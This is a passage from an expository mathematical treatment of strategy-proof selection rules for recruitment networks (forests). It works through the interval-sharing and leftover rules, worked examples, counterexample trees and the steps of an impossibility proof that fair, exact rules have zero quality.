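It also treats tied roots equally, whatever their trees look like. When several roots share the largest progeny, no agent below them can be influential, because it has less progeny than another tied root. The tied root that comes first in the random order is then the only influential agent and is selected with probability 1/2. If t roots are tied, each is equally likely to come first, so each is selected with probability 1/(2t).

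Babichenko and colleagues propose a narrower shuffle to make their rule symmetric, but it would not be enough, because alphabetical order would still break the tie between the root of a chain of three and the root of a star of three.

The approximating rules need one more correction, because the small probabilities can add up to more than 1. Suppose there are 100 agents and a single link, so that one root has progeny 2 and 98 agents are isolated. The largest root gets probability 1/2. With ε = 0.1, each isolated agent gets 0.05, so the isolated agents alone get a total of 4.9.

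Choosing a smaller ε and scaling the probabilities down slightly solves this. The approximating rules can be built from the random-order rule by replacing M(r) with the probability that rule gives each of the largest roots. An agent who would be one of the largest roots without its link gets the probability the random-order rule gives it, and these probabilities add up to at most 1. Everyone else gets at most ε/2, since no root gets more than 1/2 and the exponent is at least 1. The total is therefore at most 1 + nε/2. Dividing every probability by this number keeps the total at most 1. The divisor is the same for every forest of n agents, so the ratios do not change and the rule remains strategy-proof.

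As ε shrinks, the divisor tends to 1 and the scaled rules converge to the random-order rule, which is therefore fair in the limit. The scaling has little effect when ε is small. With 100 agents and ε = 1/10,000, for example, the divisor is 1.005. If ε = 1/n² for a group of n agents, the divisor tends to 1 as n grows, so these strictly fair rules also have quality at least 1/ln 16.

### Recruits with better chances than their recruiters

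It may still seem odd to call the rule "fair" when, in the first example, it gives b a probability of 0.5 and the root c₄ only 0.076. Everyone who leads to b also leads to c₄, and so do four more agents. Hal likewise has a better chance of being selected than Ruth, who recruited him.

The definition permits this because it compares only roots, and b is a root only in the forest without its link. There b has progeny 6 and c₄ has 4, so b should have the better chance. Strategy-proofness then requires b to keep its probability of 1/2 in the full tree, where c₄ has the larger progeny. If each of the four agents above b also had to have at least b's probability, the five probabilities would add up to at least 2.5.

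Zhang and colleagues, whose own rule also favours agents lower on the path, argue that this is reasonable because the upper agent's contribution partly relies on the lower one's. In the first example, six of the ten agents in c₄'s progeny are there through b, while b's contribution does not rely on c₄. The argument seems fair when b really did bring in most of the tree, but it is weaker for Ruth, who found Hal and might reasonably expect some credit for it. This definition of fairness does not protect that kind of contribution, even if an organiser wants to reward it.

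## An exact rule that is not fair

The logarithmic rule selects only agents from the largest tree and often selects no one. The second rule in the 2020 paper, the interval-sharing rule, can also select well-supported agents in other trees, and always selects someone. Babichenko and colleagues start from a simpler version that is exact but open to manipulation, then correct it.

### Dividing an interval among the trees

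Let P\* be the largest progeny in the forest. The first version divides the interval from P\*/2 to P\*. In any tree, the agents with progeny above P\*/2 lie on a single path that ends at the root, for the same reason as the influential agents do. Each agent on the path owns the piece of the interval between the progeny of the next agent down the path and its own. The lowest agent's piece starts at P\*/2. Together, the pieces in a tree cover the interval from P\*/2 to its root's progeny.

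A stretch from α to β carries a probability of log₂(β/α). Where pieces from different trees overlap, their owners split the probability of the overlap equally. The values telescope, as they do in the logarithmic rule, so they add up to log₂ 2 = 1 over the whole interval, however finely the agents' progenies divide it. The pieces in the largest tree cover the whole interval, so every stretch has at least one owner and the agents' probabilities always add up to 1.

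Babichenko and colleagues illustrate this with three trees, whose roots a₃, b₂ and c₁ have progenies 10, 9 and 8. In the first tree, a₁ has progeny 6 and leads to a₂, which has progeny 8 and leads to a₃. In the second, b₁ has progeny 7 and leads to b₂. The interval runs from 5 to 10, and nobody else has enough progeny to own any of it.

| Stretch | Owners | Worth | Each owner gets |
|---|---|---|---|
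| 5 to 6 | a₁, b₁, c₁ | 0.263 | 0.088 |
| 6 to 7 | a₂, b₁, c₁ | 0.222 | 0.074 |
| 7 to 8 | a₂, b₂, c₁ | 0.193 | 0.064 |
| 8 to 9 | a₃, b₂ | 0.170 | 0.085 |
| 9 to 10 | a₃ | 0.152 | 0.152 |

The root a₃, for example, gets 0.085 + 0.152, or about 0.237.

### How one agent gains by dropping its link

Agent a₁ owns only the stretch from 5 to 6, and its third of that stretch is worth 0.088. If a₁ drops its link, it becomes a root with progeny 6, and a₃ is left with 4. The largest progeny in the forest is now 9, which belongs to b₂, so the interval starts at 4.5 instead of 5. Agent a₁ then owns everything from 4.5 to 6, again with two co-owners, and gets

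⅓ log₂(6/4.5) ≈ 0.138.

Hiding the link raises its chance of winning by more than half.

No other agent in the example can gain this way. If b₁ drops its link, a₃ still has 10 and the interval doesn't move. If a₂ drops its link, the interval starts at 4.5, but a₂ doesn't gain because its piece begins at 6. The weakness affects agents in the largest tree whose piece begins at the halfway mark, because their links help determine where that mark is.

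The problem also affects some agents just below the mark. Suppose a₁ had progeny 5. It would own nothing with its link, but if it removed the link it would own the stretch from 4.5 to 5 jointly with three others (a₃ would also have progeny 5) and would get about 0.04. Babichenko and colleagues note that the problem can extend down to agents with a third of P\*.

### The correction

The rule is strategy-proof only if these agents get the higher probability whether or not they report their links. Babichenko and colleagues take the extra probability from the largest root.

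The corrected rule treats the roots as follows. Let u(z) be the number of roots with progeny at least z. A root r that is not the largest gets 0 if its progeny is at most P\*/2. Otherwise it gets

M(r; F) = (1/ln 2) ∫ dz / (z · u(z)),

where z runs over the piece that r owns. This is the equal split from the first version written as an integral: without u(z), the integral over a stretch from α to β would give log₂(β/α), and dividing by u(z) splits each point of the stretch among its owners. Agents with out-links get whatever they would get as roots after link removal. The largest root gets the probability that remains after everyone else has been served.

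The definition is recursive. An agent who removes its link can become the largest root, and its probability is then the remainder in the new forest, which depends on other agents' probabilities there. Each removal leaves one link fewer, so the calculation always ends, at the latest in the forest with no links, where everyone gets 1/n.

In the three-tree example, removing a₁'s link gives a₁ 0.138, as calculated above. The increase comes entirely from a₃'s share, and the other agents get the same as before.

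| Agent | Progeny | First version | Interval-sharing rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 6 | 0.088 | 0.138 |
| a₂ | 8 | 0.138 | 0.138 |
| a₃ (root) | 10 | 0.237 | 0.186 |
| b₁ | 7 | 0.162 | 0.162 |
| b₂ (root) | 9 | 0.149 | 0.149 |
| c₁ (root) | 8 | 0.226 | 0.226 |

The winner's expected progeny is about 8.1 out of a possible 10, compared with 5 under the logarithmic rule. Only a₃ would be the largest root without its own link, so the logarithmic rule selects a₃ half the time and otherwise selects no one.

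The difference is small for Ruth and Hal, the recruiters with progenies 7 and 4 in a single tree. If Hal hides his link, he has 4 and Ruth has 3. The interval runs from 2 to 4, and Ruth shares the stretch from 2 to 3 equally with Hal, which gives her ½ log₂(3/2), or about 0.29. Hal gets the remaining 0.71 and must keep it when he reports his link, so Ruth again gets 0.29. The winner's expected progeny is about 4.9, against 4.8 under the logarithmic rule.

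If two roots tie for the largest progeny, P\*, it makes no difference which one counts as "the largest". Nobody can lower the largest progeny by dropping a link, because at least one of the two roots is unaffected. No one therefore needs compensation, and the largest root's remainder is exactly its share in the first version. The rule treats agents in interchangeable positions alike without shuffling names, although Babichenko and colleagues describe both of their rules, including this one, as asymmetric.

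### Why the remainder is never negative

The rule is strategy-proof and exact by construction. We only need to prove that the other agents' probabilities add up to at most 1, because otherwise the largest root would have a negative probability.

Suppose a network consists of a star of 100 agents and some isolated agents. No other agent has more than half the progeny of the star's centre, so the centre wins with certainty. If the centre now links to an isolated agent, that agent becomes the root and has a progeny of 101, but the centre keeps its probability of 1 and the new root has probability 0.

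Two strong recruiters below the same root might seem to pose a greater danger, since each must be compensated separately. Take a single tree whose root has two star centres linked to it, with progenies p and q, neither above P\*/2. If the first centre drops its link, the remaining tree has progeny P\* − p. The centre's piece then runs from (P\* − p)/2 to p and has two owners, so the centre gets

½ log₂(2p/(P\* − p)),

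or nothing if its progeny is below the start of the interval. The remaining tree contains the other star and the root itself, so P\* − p is greater than q, and the first centre gets less than ½ log₂(2p/q). By the same argument the second gets less than ½ log₂(2q/p). When the two bounds are added, p and q cancel, and the sum is ½ log₂ 4 = 1. The root is left with a small positive probability.

For general forests, Babichenko and colleagues use a longer argument. They first enlarge the second-largest tree until it is as big as the largest. The root of the largest tree then gets its ordinary share of the interval, as in any tie, and this share is not negative. They then shrink the second tree back to its original size and track how the probabilities change.

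In the three-tree example, if b₂ had progeny 10 instead of 9, a₃ would share the whole stretch from 8 to 10 with it and would get probability 0.161. When b₂'s progeny falls from 10 to 9, b₂ loses ½ log₂(10/9), or 0.076. Agent a₁ gains ⅓ log₂(10/9), or 0.051, as compensation, because it could now lower the start of the interval by dropping its link. The remaining 0.025 goes to a₃, whose probability rises to 0.186.

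The same comparison holds as long as the second tree is larger than the progeny of anyone below the largest root. If only one agent needs compensation, its gain is at most the second root's loss. At most two agents on separate branches can need compensation, since each has over a third of P\*. If two do, the largest root may have to contribute, but it loses at most a third of what it had.

The calculation changes once the second tree is smaller than the progeny of the agent just below the largest root. Without its link, that agent would be the largest root, so its probability is the remainder in another forest. Babichenko and colleagues show that the changes in that remainder offset the other changes, and that the largest root loses nothing as long as the second tree has more than half of P\*.

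When the second tree is smaller than half of P\*, the second root's probability is already zero, but the agent under the largest root, whose progeny is P′, may still gain. Its further gain is at most ½ log₂(P\*/P′). The largest root still has at least this much probability when the second tree reaches half of P\*, so its probability can fall to zero but not below. This last step assumes that P′ is more than half of P\*. If it is not, no agent below the root could become the largest root by dropping a link, and the largest root always keeps a positive probability, as in the tree with two star centres.

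### A guarantee of one third

The bound on quality is much easier to prove. Suppose an agent x has a progeny smaller than P\*/3. When x drops its link, the largest progeny in the forest is still more than two thirds of P\*, so the interval starts above P\*/3. The progeny of x is below that point, so x owns no part of the interval and is never selected. Every possible winner therefore has at least a third of the largest progeny. Since the rule always selects someone, its quality is at least 1/3.

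The abstract of the 2020 paper gives a quality of 1/ln 16, or about 0.36, for both rules, but the theorem for the interval-sharing rule proves only 1/3. The proof counts every winner as having only the minimum progeny, although agents near that minimum have very little chance of winning.

A slightly finer count confirms the figure in the abstract. The agents who can win with at most 0.4 P\* all belong to the largest tree, because agents in other trees need more than half of P\*. If one of these agents drops its link, the rest of the tree keeps at least 0.6 P\*, so the interval starts at 0.3 P\* or higher and the agent has at least one co-owner. These agents lie on at most two separate paths, because each has more than a third of P\*. On each path, their pieces do not overlap and fit between 0.3 P\* and 0.4 P\*. Each path therefore gets at most ½ log₂(4/3), and the two together get at most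 log₂(4/3) ≈ 0.415.

Even if these agents have only P\*/3 each and all other winners have only 0.4 P\*, the ratio is at least

0.415 · 1/3 + 0.585 · 0.4 ≈ 0.372.

This is slightly more than 1/ln 16, the most that the logarithmic rule can guarantee. Always awarding the prize therefore need not weaken the guarantee.

The true quality of the interval-sharing rule is at most 1/2. Suppose the centres of two 100-agent stars are linked to the same root, which has a progeny of 201. The rule selects each centre with probability ½ log₂(200/101), or about 0.493, and the root with probability about 0.014. The winner nearly always has about half the largest progeny, so the ratio of the winner's expected progeny to the largest is about 0.505. This ratio approaches 1/2 as the stars grow.

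### Where proportionality fails

By the impossibility theorem, the interval-sharing rule has to violate monotonicity or proportionality. It violates both.

Babichenko and colleagues use stars of nearly equal size to show that proportionality fails. Suppose thirty agents include a star of 10 and a star of 9, and the rest are isolated. The interval runs from 5 to 10. The smaller star's centre shares the stretch from 5 to 9 and gets ½ log₂(9/5), or 0.424. The larger star's centre gets the remaining 0.576, a ratio of about 1.36. If nine of the isolated agents then form another star, three centres share the stretch from 5 to 9, and each gets 0.283 from it. The centre of the star of 10 also gets all of the stretch from 9 to 10, worth 0.152, for a total of 0.435. The ratio rises to about 1.54.

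Adding the new star lowers the probability of each of the two original centres by 0.141. The larger star's centre loses a smaller fraction of its probability, because part of that probability lies in a stretch that no competitor of size 9 can affect.

The shape of a tree can shift the ratio much further. Suppose the nine agents in the smaller star form a chain instead. The chain's root owns only the stretch from 8 to 9, because the agent below it has progeny 8. Its probability falls from 0.424 to 0.085, while the centre of the star of 10 still gets 0.576. The ratio rises to about 6.8, although both roots have the same progenies as before.

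### Where monotonicity fails

Failing proportionality is enough to make the rule unfair, but the rule also violates monotonicity, which Babichenko and colleagues do not discuss in this case. In their three-tree example, c₁ has the smallest progeny of the three roots, 8, but the highest probability, 0.226. The root a₃, with progeny 10, has probability 0.186, and b₂, with progeny 9, has probability 0.149.

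Part of this comes from how the first version divides the interval. Agent c₁ has no strong recruiter below it, so it keeps everything its tree earns, while b₂ has to leave b₁ the stretch from 5 to 7. The first version therefore already ranks c₁ above b₂. It ranks a₃ first, with 0.237, and a₃ drops below c₁ only when it has to compensate a₁.

The total probabilities for whole trees are in the expected order, at 0.463 for the first tree, 0.311 for the second and 0.226 for the third. The order is as expected in every forest, because a tree's total depends only on the progenies of the roots and never decreases as its own root's progeny grows. The links within a tree affect only which of its members gets the tree's share. An organiser who cares mainly about which recruiting network wins may therefore find the rule acceptable, but monotonicity concerns the roots themselves.

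The reversal can be much larger for them than in the three-tree example. Suppose the centre of a star of 100 links to an otherwise isolated agent, and there is a separate star of 60. The centre of the first star is selected with probability 0.868. The root it links to has progeny 101 but is selected with probability only 0.007, while the centre of the star of 60 is selected with probability 0.124, about seventeen times as high. The logarithmic rule also gives the root 0.007, but it gives the centre of the star of 60 probability zero. It stays monotone in this forest by selecting no one almost half the time.

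## A six-agent tree on which the obvious fair and exact rule fails

Both rules in the 2020 paper obtain the probabilities of agents with out-links by link removal and differ only in how they treat the roots. A simpler treatment gives all the remaining probability to the root with the largest progeny, or splits it equally if several roots tie. We can call this the leftover rule. An agent's claim is the probability that it would have without its out-link and must therefore keep.

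The leftover rule is strategy-proof and exact by construction. It is also fair in the limit, because we can approximate it by letting roots share the leftover in proportion to P^t for large t. The ratio between two roots' probabilities is then (P(x)/P(y))^t, which depends only on their progenies, and as t grows, the roots with the largest progeny get the entire leftover. Like the interval-sharing rule, the leftover rule could fail only if the claims add up to more than 1.

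### Groups of up to five

With three unlinked agents x, y and z, the leftover rule selects each with probability 1/3. If x links to y, x keeps its 1/3, y gets 2/3 and z gets 0. If y then links to z, y keeps its 2/3. Agent x now has a claim of 0, because without its link its progeny would be 1 and z's would be 2, so z gets the remaining 1/3. If x and z both link to y instead, neither has a claim, and the rule selects y with probability 1.

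The chain gives the worst ratio of the winner's expected progeny to the largest progeny:

(2 · 2/3 + 3 · 1/3) / 3 = 7/9.

*Local Bounds for Incentive Compatible Selection Mechanisms in Forests* (2024) derives the same probabilities by solving a small optimisation problem and proves that no exact strategy-proof rule for three agents has a better worst case.

The rule also works for four and five agents, so testing it only on small groups would not reveal the failure. Five agents can form forests of twenty different shapes, and the claims fit into a single lottery in all of them. The lowest ratio is 3/5, which occurs, for example, when the centre of a star of three links to an agent who has one other recruit. The centre then wins with certainty and has progeny 3, while the root has progeny 5.

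### The six-agent tree

The rule fails on a tree of six agents, y₁, y₂, x₁, x₂, x₃ and x₄. Its links are y₁→x₁→x₂→x₃→x₄ and y₂→x₂, so x₁ has progeny 2, x₂ has 4, x₃ has 5 and the root x₄ has 6.

To find the claims in this tree, we need the rule's probabilities in six smaller forests. In all of them, y₁ links to x₁ and y₂ links to x₂. Neither y₁ nor y₂ ever has a claim, because if either dropped its link, it would have progeny 1, and the other's link would still give some root a progeny of at least 2. The table therefore shows only the x's.

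| Forest | Links among the x's | Progenies of x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄ | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | x₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | none | 2, 2, 1, 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| F2 | x₁→x₂ | 2, 4, 1, 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| F3 | x₃→x₄ | 2, 2, 1, 2 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| F4 | x₁→x₂, x₃→x₄ | 2, 4, 1, 2 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 0 |
| F5 | x₂→x₃ | 2, 2, 3, 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| F6 | x₁→x₂→x₃ | 2, 4, 5, 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |

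In F1 and F3, the largest roots tie and share the probability equally. In the other four forests, one root is strictly the largest and takes what the claims leave over:

- In F2, x₁ keeps the 1/2 it has in F1, which leaves 1/2 for x₂.
- In F4, x₁ keeps the 1/3 it has in F3, which leaves 2/3 for x₂.
- In F5, x₂ keeps the 1/2 it has in F1, which leaves 1/2 for x₃. Agent x₁ is a root with progeny 2 against 3, so it gets nothing.
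- In F6, x₁ keeps its 0 from F5 and x₂ keeps its 1/2 from F2, which leaves 1/2 for x₃.

Now consider the full tree. Without x₂'s link it becomes F4, so x₂ must keep 2/3. Without x₃'s link it becomes F6, so x₃ must keep 1/2. These two claims already add up to

2/3 + 1/2 = 7/6.

No one else has a claim, so x₄ would need a probability of −1/6. Scaling the two claims down to fit would again reward agents for hiding their links.

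The six-agent tree is the smallest case of a tree that Babichenko and colleagues use in their impossibility proof. They link the centres of four stars in a chain. The first two stars have b agents each and the last two have a agents each, with b at least 2a. Setting a = 1 and b = 2 gives the six-agent tree. Their paper does not include this numerical example.

### Where the extra sixth comes from

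The rule takes each agent's claim from a different forest, and nothing in it ensures that the claims sum to 1. In F6, x₂ and x₃ have probability 1/2 each, which sums to 1. The full tree differs from F6 only in the link from x₃ to x₄. Under strategy-proofness, this link cannot change x₃'s own probability, but it can change x₂'s, which rises from 1/2 to 2/3.

x₂'s share rises because the link from x₃ to x₄ reduces what x₁ gets when x₁ and x₂ are both roots. Without that link, x₁ and x₂ are the only roots with progeny 2, so each gets 1/2. With it, x₄ also has progeny 2, so each of the three gets 1/3. When x₁ then links to x₂, x₁ keeps its share and x₂ gets the rest, which is 1/2 without the link from x₃ to x₄ and 2/3 with it. In the full tree, the rule must therefore give x₂ the larger share as well as giving x₃ a share that was calculated from the smaller one.

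The interval-sharing rule, which is exact but not fair, avoids the problem. It gives the same probabilities as the leftover rule in F1 to F4, but in F5 it also gives something to x₁, the second-largest root:

½ log₂(2/1.5) ≈ 0.21.

Since x₂ keeps its 1/2, only about 0.29 remains for x₃. The same division carries over to F6, so x₃'s claim in the full tree is 0.29 instead of 0.50. The two claims add up to about 0.96, and x₄ gets the remaining 0.04. The interval-sharing rule can give x₂ its extra sixth because the largest root does not get everything left over.

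### Large powers, small powers and other weights

The leftover rule is only a limit of fair rules, but the fair rules that approximate it, with weights P^t, also fail on this tree when t is large enough. Each claim in the tree results from a fixed number of additions, multiplications and divisions, so the claims of x₂ and x₃ approach 2/3 and 1/2 as t grows, and their total eventually exceeds 1.

A power of t = 10 is large enough. A root with progeny 2 then has 1,024 times the weight of an isolated agent, and the claims of x₂ and x₃ are about 0.67 and 0.49, for a total of 1.16. Most of the difference from 7/6 comes from F5, where x₁ now gets nearly 0.01.

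A small power t can keep the claims on this tree from adding up to more than 1. When t is close to 0, the rule is close to the uniform lottery, under which the five agents with links have claims of 1/6 each. But a rule with any fixed power has zero quality, as literal proportion does, because enough isolated agents together outweigh a star of any fixed size. To keep the quality positive, the organiser would have to raise t without limit as the group grows.

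The leftover rule also fails if we add isolated agents to the six-agent tree. An isolated agent has progeny 1, and every forest in the table has a root with at least 2, so the new agents get nothing and the table stays the same. The example therefore works for any group of six or more. With the weights P^t, the isolated agents get some probability, but we can make their total as small as we like by increasing t. For a thousand of them, t = 20 keeps their combined probability in F1 below 0.001. Babichenko and colleagues likewise note that they can add two isolated agents to their tree without invalidating the proof.

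Weights other than powers can be both fair and safe on this tree. Suppose progenies of 2 and 3 have equal weight, a progeny of 1 has almost none, and progenies of 4 or more have vastly more. In F5, x₁ and x₃ split the leftover 1/2 equally, so each gets about 1/4. Agent x₃ still has about 1/4 in F6, and the claims of x₂ and x₃ in the full tree add up to only about 11/12. The leftover rule and its close approximations therefore fail on the six-agent tree, but proving the general theorem requires stars whose sizes depend on the weights.

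### Breaking ties in a fixed order

The fractions in the table first appear when tied roots share the probability in F1 and F3, so the equal split may be causing the failure. The organiser could instead fix an order of names in advance and give the whole leftover to whichever of the largest roots comes first. This violates proportionality, because tied roots no longer have equal chances, but it might preserve exactness and most of the appeal of monotonicity.

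On the six-agent tree, only the order of x₁, x₂ and x₄ matters. For five of the six possible orders, the claims of x₂ and x₃ add up to exactly 1. The exception is the order x₄, x₁, x₂:

- In F3, x₄ wins the tie, so x₁ gets nothing. It therefore has no claim in F4, where x₂ gets probability 1.
- In F1, x₁ wins the tie, so x₂ gets nothing. It therefore has no claim in F5, and x₁ keeps its 1 in F2, which also leaves x₂ without a claim in F6. In both F5 and F6, x₃ gets probability 1.

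In the full tree, x₂ and x₃ have claims of 1 each, which total 2. The average total over the six orders is (5 · 1 + 2)/6 = 7/6, the same as under the equal split. A rule has to work wherever the agents stand in the network, so one bad order is enough to make it fail. Whatever order the organiser fixes, the first three people could be x₄, x₁ and x₂.

A slightly larger tree causes the same failure without any ties. It consists of stars of 4, 3, 3 and 2 agents, with centres c₁, c₂, c₃ and c₄ linked in a chain, c₁→c₂→c₃→c₄. The outer agents never have a claim, because without their links they would have progeny 1. In each of the smaller forests, one root has strictly the largest progeny, and one centre wins with certainty.

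| Links among the centres | Progenies of the roots | Certain winner |
|---|---|---|
| none | 4, 3, 3, 2 | c₁ |
| c₁→c₂ | 7, 3, 2 | c₁ |
| c₃→c₄ | 4, 3, 5 | c₄ |
| c₁→c₂, c₃→c₄ | 7, 5 | c₂ |
| c₂→c₃ | 4, 6, 2 | c₃ |
| c₁→c₂→c₃ | 10, 2 | c₃ |

When no centres are linked, c₁ has the largest progeny and is selected with probability 1. It keeps that probability after linking to c₂, so c₂ has probability 0 even though its progeny is now 7.

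If c₃ also links to c₄, agent c₁ no longer has a claim, because without its own link it would have progeny 4 against 5 for c₄. Agent c₃ has no claim either, because without its link it would have progeny 3 against 7 for c₂. Agent c₂ therefore gets probability 1.

The other route to the full chain starts with c₂ linking to c₃. Agent c₂ has no claim, because c₁ wins when no centres are linked, so c₃ gets probability 1. If c₁ then links to c₂, c₁ still has no claim, because without its link c₁ would have 4 and c₃ would have 6. Agent c₂ has no claim either, because without its link to c₃ the forest would be the one in the table's second row, where c₁ wins. So c₃ again gets probability 1.

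In the full chain, c₂ must keep the selection probability of 1 that it has without its link to c₃, and c₃ must keep the probability of 1 that it has without its link to c₄. These probabilities add up to 2, so c₄ would need a probability of −1 to bring the total to 1. The result is the same whether ties are split equally or broken by a fixed or random order, because no two roots ever tie for the largest progeny.

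## The proof for every fair and exact rule

The six-agent tree rules out the leftover rule and its close approximations, but it does not rule out every choice of weights. Babichenko and colleagues prove that no choice of weights works in large groups. Their theorem states that any strategy-proof, fair and exact selection rule on forests has quality 0.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose a rule with all three properties has positive quality, and choose a positive number Q below that quality. Then, for every forest on a large enough group, the winner's expected progeny is at least Q times the largest progeny. From this assumption, the proof takes four steps to reach a tree on which the probabilities add up to more than 1. The tree has the same form as the six-agent tree, but the sizes of its stars depend on the rule.

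### Step 1: the roots share by weight

The first step shows that, once agents with out-links have received their claims, the roots divide the rest in proportion to fixed weights.

Fix the number of agents, n. Let S_i be the forest with one star of i agents and n − i isolated agents. Define f(1) = 1 and, for each i from 2 to n − 1,

f(i) = (probability of the star's centre in S_i) / (probability of an isolated agent in S_i).

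A fair rule gives everyone a positive probability, so the denominator is never zero. By proportionality, all isolated agents in S_i have the same probability, so it does not matter which one we use.

Now take a forest F with at least three roots, two of which, x and y, have progenies i and j. Because there is a third root, i + j is less than n. We can therefore build another forest from a star of i agents, a star of j agents and at least one isolated agent, z. Proportionality gives three facts:

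- The chances of x and y in F are in the same ratio as the chances of the two centres in the new forest.
- The centre of the star of i has f(i) times the chance of z, as in S_i.
- The centre of the star of j has f(j) times the chance of z, as in S_j.

So the chances of x and y are in the ratio f(i) to f(j). This holds for every pair of roots, and exactness requires the roots to use up everything that the claims leave. For every root r,

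M(r; F) = (1 − total claims) · f(P(r)) / [sum of f(P(r′)) over all roots r′].

Strategy-proofness determines each claim from a forest with one fewer link and one more root, where the same formula applies. Repeating this step leads back to the forest with no links, where everyone has probability 1/n. The weight function f therefore determines the whole rule on forests with at least three roots. For the uniform lottery, f is 1 everywhere.

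The formula can fail when there are only two roots. In a group of five, there can be no third root alongside roots with progenies 3 and 2. Proportionality therefore never links their ratio to an isolated agent, so the rule may set a ratio other than f(3)/f(2). The proof handles this case at the end.

The step resembles a theorem about choice by the psychologist Duncan Luce, which Cerreia-Vioglio, Lindberg and colleagues (2020) extend in *A Canon of Probabilistic Rationality*. Luce proved that if every option has a positive chance and the odds between two options do not depend on what else is on offer, the chances must be proportional to fixed weights. In his setting any two options can appear on their own or alongside any others, but in a forest the roots' progenies always add up to n, so the argument here needs a third root.

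Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues drop the assumption that every option has a positive chance of being chosen. The chooser then narrows the options to the best ones under some fixed ranking and uses weights only to choose among those. The leftover rule treats roots this way, giving equal weights to the largest.

Economists use similar formulas for contests in which people compete through effort. Skaperdas (1996), in *Contest success functions*, derived the general weighted form from an independence axiom of the same kind. He also characterised two special cases, in which the chances of winning depend on the ratio of the efforts or on their difference. With progeny in place of effort, the weights P^t have the ratio form, and the powers of ε that approximate the logarithmic rule have the difference form.

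### Step 2: positive quality makes the weights steep

The next step uses the assumption about quality to show that if one size is at least 2/Q² times another, the ratio of their weights grows faster than n.

Consider a forest with one star of L agents, where all the other agents form stars of a smaller size s. (If the numbers do not divide evenly, the few agents left over stay isolated.) Let p be the probability of the large star's centre. Everyone else has progeny at most s, so the winner's expected progeny is at most pL + (1 − p)s. It must also be at least QL, which gives

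p ≥ (Q − s/L) / (1 − s/L).

If L is more than s/Q, the right-hand side is positive. It does not depend on n, so the large star's centre must have at least this probability of being selected, however many small stars there are.

Suppose there are N small stars. By step 1, the large star's centre gets at most a fraction f(L)/(f(L) + N·f(s)) of the total probability. For this fraction to be at least p, we need

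f(L)/f(s) ≥ N · p/(1 − p).

Since N is about n/s, the ratio of the weights grows at least in proportion to n.

If L is at least 2s/Q², we can use this argument twice. The numbers s/Q and 2s/Q are more than 1 apart, so there is a whole number between them. A star of that size is more than 1/Q times as large as a star of size s, and a star of size L is more than 1/Q times as large as this middle star. Each comparison contributes a factor proportional to n, so f(L)/f(s) grows at least in proportion to n².

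For example, suppose a rule guarantees a ratio of 1/2 in groups of 1,000. With a star of 3 among 997 isolated agents, the centre must be selected with probability at least 1/4, so f(3) is at least 332 times f(1). With a star of 8 among 330 stars of 3 and two isolated agents, the centre of the star of 8 must be selected with probability at least 1/5, so f(8) is at least 82 times f(3). An agent with progeny 8 therefore has more than 27,000 times the weight of an isolated agent. In a group of a million, the factor would have to be about a million times larger, so the organiser cannot use the same weights for every group size.

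### Step 3: four linked stars overspend

The contradiction comes from a tree of four stars whose centres form a chain, x₁→x₂→x₃→x₄. The stars of x₁ and x₂ have b agents each, and those of x₃ and x₄ have a agents each. The centres therefore have progenies b, 2b, a + 2b and 2a + 2b. Any other agents in the group stay isolated.

Two ratios describe how the weights behave around these sizes:

k = f(b)/f(2a) and m = f(a + b)/f(2a).

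Babichenko and colleagues assume four conditions, where a and b may depend on n:

1. b ≥ 2a.
2. f(1)/f(b) shrinks faster than 1/n.
3. m ≥ 7k².
4. f(a)/f(2a) tends to 0 as n grows.

In another version of the paper, Babichenko and colleagues list only conditions 1 and 2 in the lemma, but the proof there uses all four.

Monotonicity implies that f never decreases. If a larger size had a smaller weight, the rule would favour the centre of the smaller star in a forest with one star of each size. By condition 1, k is therefore at least 1.

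Condition 2 lets us ignore everyone except the four centres. When an isolated or outer agent's link is absent, the agent has progeny 1 and some root still has progeny at least b. The agent's selection probability is therefore at most f(1)/f(b), and the sum of these probabilities over all such agents tends to 0. Under Condition 4, roots with progeny a are negligible compared with roots with progeny 2a or more.

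The table uses the same six smaller forests as the six-agent example. Its last column gives the values needed for the full chain, leaving out amounts that vanish as n grows.

| Forest | Links among the centres | Progenies of x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄ | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | none | b, b, a, a | x₁ and x₂: 1/2 each |
| F2 | x₁→x₂ | b, 2b, a, a | x₂: 1/2; x₃: 0 |
| F3 | x₃→x₄ | b, b, a, 2a | x₁: k/(2k + 1) |
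| F4 | x₁→x₂, x₃→x₄ | b, 2b, a, 2a | x₂: at least (k + 1)/(2k + 1) · m/(m + 1) |
| F5 | x₂→x₃ | b, b, a + b, a | x₁: at most k/(2(k + m)) |
| F6 | x₁→x₂→x₃ | b, 2b, a + 2b, a | x₃: at least m/(2(k + m)) |

In F1, x₁ and x₂ have equal weights and the other two centres are negligible. In F2, x₁ still has 1/2 and x₂ has nearly all the rest.

The link from x₃ to x₄ in F3 creates a root with progeny 2a. Its weight is 1/k times that of x₁, so x₁ gets k/(2k + 1), which is less than 1/2. In F4, x₁ keeps this share and x₃ has a claim of almost 0, which leaves (k + 1)/(2k + 1) for the roots x₂ and x₄. The weight of x₂ is f(2b), which is at least f(a + b), and f(a + b) is m times the weight of x₄. So x₂ gets at least m/(m + 1) of what remains.

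The claim about x₃ follows from F5 and F6. In F5, x₂ keeps its 1/2 from F1, and x₁ and x₃ split the other half in the ratio k to m. In F6, x₁ keeps what it had in F5 and x₂ keeps its 1/2 from F2. Almost all the remaining probability goes to x₃, because the only other root with a star, x₄, has progeny a.

In the full chain, x₂ must keep its probability from F4 and x₃ must keep its probability from F6. Their claims add up to at least

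(k + 1)/(2k + 1) · m/(m + 1) + m/(2(k + m)).

As m grows, this approaches (k + 1)/(2k + 1) + 1/2, which equals 1 + 1/(4k + 2). When k = 1 the limit is 7/6, the total on the six-agent tree.

Condition 3 ensures that m is large enough for the sum to exceed 1. When k = 1, the sum is 7m/(6(m + 1)), which exceeds 1 only if m is above 6. With m = 7, it equals 49/48. When k is larger, the competitor x₄ takes less from x₁ in F3, so the possible gain is smaller, at most 1/(4k + 2). In F5, x₁ gets up to k/(2(k + m)), which reduces x₃'s claim. The gain outweighs this loss only if m is more than 2k².

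With m at least 7k², Babichenko and colleagues show that the total is at least

1 + 1/(48k),

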